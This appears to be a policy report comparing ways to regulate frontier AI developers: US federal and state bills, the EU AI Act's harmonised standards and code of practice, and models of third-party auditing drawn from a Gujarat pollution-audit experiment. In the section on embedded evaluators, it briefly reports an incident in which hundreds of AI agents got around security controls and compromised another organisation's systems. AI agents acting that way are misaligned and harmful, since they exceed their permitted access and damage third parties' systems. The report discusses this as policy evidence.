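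The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it what LawAI calls a "quasi-regulatory role". One argument for the move is that NIST has little power to punish anyone, which helps it get companies to share information voluntarily. Developers may become more guarded with NIST's scientists if the same agency can fine them or hold up a product. But separating the people who write the rules from the people who run the tests could produce rules that nobody can measure compliance with.

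Regulatory capture is a risk with all three. A law that lets companies write their own frameworks already gives the industry most of what it could get from a captured agency. Agencies are vulnerable less directly, because the people who understand frontier models are few and move between jobs. For example, after working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an agency's staff may hesitate to confront a developer they expect to work for one day.

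Large companies can also benefit from a strong agency. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would strengthen CAISI as the lead federal body and displace state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company may simply prefer one capable regulator to fifty. But companies would also have only one agency to lobby, and a company with dozens of policy staff can file detailed comments on every draft, while a small campaign group has to choose which drafts to comment on.

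Rulemaking does at least put some of this lobbying on the record. An agency normally publishes the comments it receives and has to explain why it changed its draft, whereas a legislator can accept a company's amendment after a private meeting without ever explaining why. Capture therefore seems a better argument for strict procedures and limits on job-switching than for having the legislature write the technical detail.

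Agency officials also answer to elected politicians, though less directly. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules, so senators would apparently have no vote on the choice. A new administration can quickly reverse its predecessor's rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and some model weights. The next administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, two days before most compliance was due. Supporters of a strict safety rule may therefore want its main limits in the statute, because a new president cannot repeal a statute alone.

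### How long the rules take

Agencies have a mixed record on speed, although people often prefer them to legislatures because they can act faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2012 that the federal workplace-safety agency took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The Department of Agriculture proposed its meat-safety rule in February 1995 and finished it in July 1996. Large plants had until January 1998 to adopt hazard plans, and the smallest had until January 2000.

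California's legislature, by contrast, took less than nine months to pass SB 53 and get it signed. A state with one party firmly in control can evidently legislate faster than many federal agencies can regulate. Congress, however, has yet to pass any frontier AI safety law. A federal agency has the advantage of being able to revise a rule without needing a majority in both chambers each time.

The 180-day deadlines in the July FRONTIER Act look very short compared with this record. A 60-day comment period and one full 90-day White House review would leave 30 days to write a draft, read the comments and produce a final rule. The Under Secretary would have to do this for three rules at once, with a new office. A statute can exempt an agency from some of the usual steps, and an agency can sometimes skip public comment in an emergency, but a rushed rule is easier to challenge in court.

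Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given capability would meanwhile fall by a factor of

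6^1.5 ≈ 15

CAISI needs time to hire people and build tests, and the main duties in Illinois's law also start almost 18 months after it was signed. But some duties, such as reporting incidents and preserving test records, need no new science. A company could start on these within weeks, so there is little reason to delay them until the harder rules are ready.

California's SB 27 would take effect faster because the legislature would put its limits on research in the statute, as Lifland and colleagues explain. The limits would apply from 1 April 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction. Legislators would have to choose the missing numbers in that time, with less evidence than an agency would gather. They could reduce the risk of a bad choice by letting an agency replace the numbers later, after the normal procedure.

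Congress has also used temporary limits to make agencies meet their deadlines. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency didn't set them in time, a ban on burying the untreated waste would take effect automatically. Lawyers call this a "hammer". The agency largely kept to the schedule, and the waste industry had a strong reason to want the standards finished.

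An AI statute could work the same way by requiring the strongest safeguards until the agency published its pass mark. Developers who found those safeguards too expensive would then have a reason to help the agency finish. If the law imposed nothing until the final rule, they would gain from delay.

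## Europe's use of standards bodies and codes of practice

Under the original text of the EU's AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, whether or not the technical standards explaining them were finished. This gave the standards bodies a reason to finish on time, but the standards were late and legislators postponed the duties. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice instead. Independent experts wrote it in just over nine months, and the duties for these models began on schedule.

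"High-risk" refers to how an AI system is used, so the term has little to do with the frontier models in the American state laws. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants and scoring borrowers. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and medical devices, in which AI may serve as a safety component.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this how many mistakes are too many, or whether it should measure them separately for men and women. Under the approach European product law has broadly followed since 1985, legislators write the "essential requirements" and standards bodies work out the technical detail. A company doesn't have to follow the resulting harmonised standard,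 but if it does, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023, the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The request covered ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it may check whether a standard meets the law's requirements but may not interfere with the technical content.

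The national bodies collect public comments on each draft and then vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the draft passes, the Commission assesses it and can publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of compliance takes effect only once the reference is published. The European Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this process. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to national members for comment in October 2025. They approved the final text on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost 41 months after the Commission's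 request.

EN 18286 appears to be the only harmonised AI standard in force at the start of December 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the rest as in development. EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company organises its work. The maker of the applicant-ranking software can now show that it has a proper management system, but no harmonised standard yet covers the software's accuracy.

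The Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI, could be used instead of a new standard. It decided against this because "risk" means something different in ISO/IEC 42001 than in the AI Act, and the two have different aims. For example, a company can manage the risks to its own business well and still treat job applicants unfairly.

### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

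The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, the Commission revised the request in June and gave them until August, which they also missed. JTC 21 works by consensus, so it is slow when experts disagree. The drafts also had quality problems. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found faults in the level of technical detail and in how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, which somewhat reduced the broad participation that is supposed to justify the system.

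Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance. It wanted to preserve a process that reflects a consensus between industry and society. But this also put the committee under little pressure from Article 41, the only power in the Act that the Commission could have used to replace the committee's work.

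In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay itself, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The proposal linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, with final dates in case the support never came. This was fair to companies, since they would not have to follow rules that nobody had explained. But it would have let companies with experts on JTC 21 gain from delay, up to the final dates. The legislators dropped the link and chose fixed dates.

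Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but they disagreed over Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the high-risk duties would have begun.

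| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The delay also exempts more products, because the duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect until its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program to private employers without meeting the duties, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply.

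In a further concession to machinery makers, most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The package made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that the EU had mainly gained time for itself. Most of the duties are indeed as vague as before. If the remaining standards are late again, companies can cite the 2026 postponement as a precedent for another.

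### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, examined 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission responded by citing the results of a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

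The two results may be closer than they look. The Observatory's percentages come to about 79 people from companies and consultancies, 23 academics and 13 from civil society, leaving about 28 others. If all 28 worked for public bodies or for themselves, the non-corporate side would have 64 of the 143 seats. It would then have a majority if just eight consultants described themselves as independent. This assumes that both counts covered roughly the same people, which outsiders can't check. Even the Commission can't see whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only the national body that appointed each of them.

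The Commission also defends industry's part in the work. Turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work in industry, and companies are the main users of the standards. A standard written without them might require a test that nobody can run. But as with weapons tests, technical expertise doesn't determine how much error is acceptable, and a committee on AI standards has to make some of those decisions too.

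A head count probably understates the companies' advantage, because a large firm can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU tries to compensate by funding groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, including AI. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, that pays for three or four people. Some of these groups still have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

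### Whether the public may read the law

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write and sell them. In March 2024, after the Commission had refused two non-profits' requests for copies of standards, the court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024).

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted to see the committee's minutes and its members' affiliations. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and said it is part of the code of conduct read out at meetings. But under the same code, experts who use information from outside the official minutes may not name another participant or that person's employer without consent.

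After the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Those interests include selling drafts. For example, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80.

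The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. She still asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

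Under the Commission's reading of the 2024 ruling, which may well be right, the public can find out what a standard requires but not who argued for a weaker version. Lobbying over an American agency's rule normally leaves more of a public record than lobbying inside JTC 21.

### The fight over general-purpose models

Companies tried early on to keep their general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk category. In a 2022 paper that TIME later obtained, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, then called "foundation models".

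In November 2023, with negotiations on the AI Act almost finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models in place of statutory requirements. Developers would publish information about each model's abilities and limits and would at first face no penalties. The governments argued that the risk came from applications of AI, not from the underlying technology. On this view, a hospital's diagnostic tool might need strict rules, but the model inside it would not.

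Press reports attributed much of this position to two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. The companies' argument had some merit, because a rival such as Google could afford compliance far more easily than a start-up could. The governments also had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor to the American laboratories, so the lobbying may have reinforced a view they already held. Some members of Parliament felt misled when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act.

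That deal, in December 2023, kept binding duties and fines, but the heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk and are very short. Under Article 55, a developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A separate article covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models more widely. The Act left the detail to a code of practice. This resembles what the three governments had asked for, except that a developer who ignores the code must still comply with the law.

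### Writing the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, started the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. They included developers, academics and campaign groups, but independent experts did the writing. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on governance. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, who later led *Trust but Verify*, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*.

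The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers also got separate workshops with the chairs. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the 2 May deadline but just over three weeks before the duties began.

The safety chapter's ten commitments turn some of the Act's open-ended duties into specific rules. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", for example, and the code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Other parts leave more to the company. Each signatory chooses how much systemic risk is acceptable, but it must decide this in advance and may not release a model that exceeds the limit. A company with lax criteria could still release a dangerous model, but the code goes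 further than California's SB 53, which requires no such limit.

Companies fought particularly hard over external evaluation. The first draft called for independent expert testing before a company deployed a model with systemic risk. In February 2025 Google's and Meta's senior policy executives attacked the emerging code in public, and one of the industry's main objections was that Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers. The third draft excused a developer whose model was "sufficiently safe". In the final version, a signatory can skip external evaluators in two situations:

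- The model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already met the code's conditions.
- The signatory has looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any.

The exception for similar models is sensible if the comparison is sound, since few people know how to test for biological-weapon risks and they should spend their time on new dangers. The exception for a failed search is harder to defend because the developer largely controls how attractive the work is. It sets the pay, the time allowed and the evaluators' access to the model, so it could make a poor offer, receive no suitable applications and proceed without outside evaluators. The AI Office can question whether the search was genuine, but probably only after the developer has made its plans for release.

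Campaigners also lost some of what they wanted when the third draft moved discrimination and several other risks to fundamental rights to a list that developers could consider but did not have to assess in every case. The final code is much more detailed on catastrophic risks, where its chairs had the most expertise, than on harms such as unfair treatment.

### Who signed, and what followed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published the first list of signatories, about two dozen companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and code could slow AI development in Europe. Mistral signed only a week after joining the call for a two-year pause, which suggests that European developers objected less to the code than to the rest of the Act.

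Meta refused to sign the code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting to other rules, including those on copyright. The large Chinese developers did not sign. Companies that refused must still comply with the Act, but they have to show the AI Office in other ways that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

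For the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, and it promised to work with signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It does not appear to have fined a model developer so far. Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

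Much of the visible follow-up has been more explanation. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It distinguishes between the people who oversee a risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance about it, and offers companies a checklist. Developers evidently needed more detail than the Act and the code gave them, and the Commission published this part of it almost 15 months after the duties began.

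The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of compliance. Signatories can still rely on a code that the AI Office judges adequate, but the Commission has lost one possible way of extending it to non-signatories such as Meta.

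### What each method gained and lost

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts whom national bodies appoint | Independent experts whom the AI Office chose |
| Who approves it | National bodies by vote, then the Commission | The AI Office and a board of member states |
| Time to the first finished text in force | Almost 41 months | About ten months |
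| What a company gains by following it | A presumption of compliance | A recognised way to show compliance |
| What happened to the duties | Legislators postponed them | They began on time |

The code was written much faster, partly because a small group controlled the text and no national vote followed. The drafters also faced a credible deadline, because the Act would have let the Commission write common rules for developers itself if they had not finished by 2 August 2025. The Commission had a similar power over high-risk systems but showed little interest in using it.

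The standards bodies also had a harder task. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. Many parts of the code would fail that checklist, since it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations without specifying most of them. Some of the 41 months therefore went into making the standards more precise than the code was meant to be. Even so, the one standard in force covers management, and neither method has yet produced a pass mark for a dangerous capability.

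Neither EN 18286 nor the code clearly has the better claim to legitimacy. National standards bodies voted on EN 18286, but the public can't see who shaped it. The code's drafts and the names of its chairs were public, but the chairs were unelected and no parliament voted on the final text. For rules about catastrophic risk, public drafts seem more valuable than votes by standards bodies, because outside experts can't find loopholes before the rules are final unless they can read the drafts.

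Companies influenced both the standards and the code, in different ways. Their experts on JTC 21 help write the standards, often out of public view. Independent authors wrote the code, so companies had to persuade them, but they could also threaten not to sign. This gave the largest developers considerable leverage, because a voluntary code without Google or OpenAI would have been nearly useless. That leverage probably helps explain why the demand for outside testing got weaker. A harmonised standard doesn't need signatures, so a single company can't block it by withdrawing.

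The Commission could eventually ask CEN and CENELEC to turn the code of practice into harmonised standards for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had made no such request by October 2026. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take effect in about June 2030. The AI Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years, so it could have revised the code twice by then.

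## Who checks that companies comply

The EU's code of practice leaves developers to find their own outside evaluators. American legislators have considered several other arrangements. A law can let a company check itself, make it hire an outsider, have the government license or assign the outsider, or put government staff inside the company.

### What a checker does

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model helps novices make a biological weapon. An auditor could find from the company's records that it skipped the test. An evaluator could test the model again and find that the company's test was too easy.

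An auditor mainly needs internal documents and interviews with staff. An evaluator needs access to the model, preferably including a version with its safeguards switched off, because refusals can hide what the model can do. Someone checking how a company uses an unreleased model also needs the company's internal logs while the work is going on.

| Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Usual access | Who sees the full report |
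|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The company | The company | Whatever managers allow | Managers and perhaps the board |
| An evaluator the company hires | The company | The company | What the contract or the law grants | The company, and others if the law says so |
| An evaluator with a government licence | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | What the law or licence requires | The company and usually the regulator |
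| An evaluator the government assigns | The government | The company through a fee, or taxpayers | What the law requires | The regulator and usually the company |
| Government staff inside the company | The government | Taxpayers, or the company through a fee | Models, records and staff, day to day | The government |

The company's own staff know the most about the model and can start checking it the earliest, so every arrangement relies on them to some extent. But they work for managers who want to release the model.

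### Why a hired evaluator may go easy

An outside evaluator has no product to launch, but it does want the company to hire it again next year. Let F be the value of the client's future business and p the extra chance of losing that business after an honest but unfavourable report. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L what the evaluator would then lose. Honesty pays if

q × L > p × F

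Suppose the evaluator expects $15 million in future fees from the client, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing them by 40 percentage points. An honest unfavourable report then has an expected cost of $6 million. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $100 million, its expected cost is $2 million, so the false report is cheaper.

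These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two possible fixes. If the regulator repeated one audit in five and caught every false report it checked, the expected cost of lying would rise to at least $20 million. If the government chose the evaluator, the company couldn't punish an honest report by hiring someone else, and p would fall to about zero.

Safety evidence is often ambiguous, and even an honest evaluator who depends on a client may interpret it in the client's favour.

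### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these fixes comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

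Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits and randomly chose about half for four changes:

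- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

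The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some of the plants still under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

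The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat visits would do little to deter an auditor who still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

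### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

The conflict of interest is probably worse in AI. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load that lost a client lost a fifteenth of its work. An AI evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth. Having a reputation to protect does not guarantee a strict audit, though it might make evaluators with famous clients more careful than small firms in Gujarat were. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had such a reputation and still approved Enron's accounts.

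Random assignment would be less useful with so few companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three evaluators were qualified to test frontier models, a developer could stay on good terms with all three, for example by giving them other work. But a central fund and a fixed fee would work as well for five developers as for 473 plants.

An audit is easier to repeat on an AI model than on a factory, whose emissions change from day to day, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a second team to test. The two teams should get similar results on a fixed set of questions, but they could honestly disagree about how easily an attacker could break the safeguards, because that result depends on the testers' skill. If a regulator oversaw five developers, each audited once a year, repeating one audit in five would mean only one repeat a year. It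 would do better to repeat part of every audit.

The fall in pollution depended on Gujarat's numerical limits and on a regulator that punished the worst offenders, so a truthful report could get a plant into trouble. Most AI safety laws lack an equivalent, so a truthful audit of a developer with a weak safety framework would find that the company had kept its weak promises. Better auditors would therefore do the most good under a law that also set a minimum level of safety.

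### Evaluators that companies hire

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, both require large developers only to disclose whether they used it, although the SB 53 bill briefly included a mandate for outside evaluation in 2025.

The White House has obtained a somewhat stronger promise without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The two-page document describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check the monitoring as well, and send the reports to an independent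 board committee.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

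These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies choose the auditors and write the internal standards, and the auditors report to the companies' own boards. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The Accord has the same conflict of interest as the old system in Gujarat, but without a regulator that could revoke an auditor's certificate.

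The Accord's measures could still become enforceable. According to its text, governments may eventually want to write them into law. A company could also make its promise of an external auditor enforceable in California by writing that promise into its SB 53 safety framework.

Illinois is the first state to make outside audits compulsory. SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike accountants, AI safety auditors are only starting to write such standards, so the first few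 audits may largely determine what the phrase means.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents it redacted for publication. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The summary can leave out much of the report.

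McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the developer and the auditor must have no financial interest in each other except the fee, and that the fee must not depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bribery. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the following year, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

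The auditor's question is also quite narrow. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits confirm compliance with the companies' "own standards". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". A developer that ran nine of the ten tests it had promised might pass, even if it skipped the one for biological weapons.

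### Evaluators that the government licenses, assigns or employs

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up the voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations that begins in January, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A legislative committee's analysis describes the verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California State Assembly. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited, but they could give the state a list of vetted evaluators for any law that does require audits.

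According to Hashim and colleagues, two of the three federal bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would also rely on independent verification organisations instead of having the government test models. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the regulator would license these organisations and could remove an evaluator it caught lying, which raises L in the formula above. But if developers can choose among the licensed organisations, they can still look for the most lenient one.

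Credit ratings show what can go wrong when companies pay their own evaluators. Agencies that rate companies' debt register with American regulators, yet many are paid by the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. To avoid this problem, a federal law could license AI evaluators and also assign them to companies, with fees set in advance.

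California's newest proposal, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), would take the choice away from the developer by placing "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the evaluators as third-party auditors, so they would work at the company without being its employees. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

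The argument for embedding evaluators at AI companies mostly concerns what happens before a release. According to a lawyer in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and compromised another organisation's systems last summer, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a report to the state, and that much of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosures. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could notice such an incident the same day, while an auditor who visits once a year might learn of it months later.

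AB 1 would also make developers assess catastrophic risk before they use a model internally, not just before they release it. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would struggle to enforce the one-hour deadline if nobody outside the company knew when the hour began, so the embedded evaluators would make the reporting rules much more credible.

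Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's views. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in their own study, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. The state could also rotate evaluators between companies. Rotation does little when the client chooses the replacement, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows, but under AB 1 the state would choose.

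The SAFE AI draft goes furthest and would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for their next contract, and those with security clearances can use classified information about real weapons programmes. But an administration could press them to pass a model quickly to stay ahead of China, or to delay one because it disliked the company. Publishing the test methods in advance and letting developers appeal would make either kind of pressure easier to spot.

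| Law, bill or scheme | Who checks | Is the check compulsory? | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | An outside evaluator, if the developer wants one | No | At the developer's choice |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | No | Hiring due by 31 December 2026; no date for a report |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the company hires | Yes, for large developers | Every year from 2028 |
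| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Verification organisations with a federal licence | Yes, for the very largest developers | After the licensing rules are ready |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | Yes | Before release |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Embedded evaluators the state assigns | Yes, for large developers | Continuously |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Before internal or external deployment |

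### Secrets, security and the shortage of evaluators

Developers can reasonably worry that an evaluator will learn their training methods and take them to a competitor. Rotation increases this risk, because each evaluator would eventually know the secrets of several companies. Financial auditors and bank examiners have the same kind of access, and the law requires them to keep what they learn confidential and penalizes leaks. A statute could add a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI already accept some of this risk, since CSIS reports that all five have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release.

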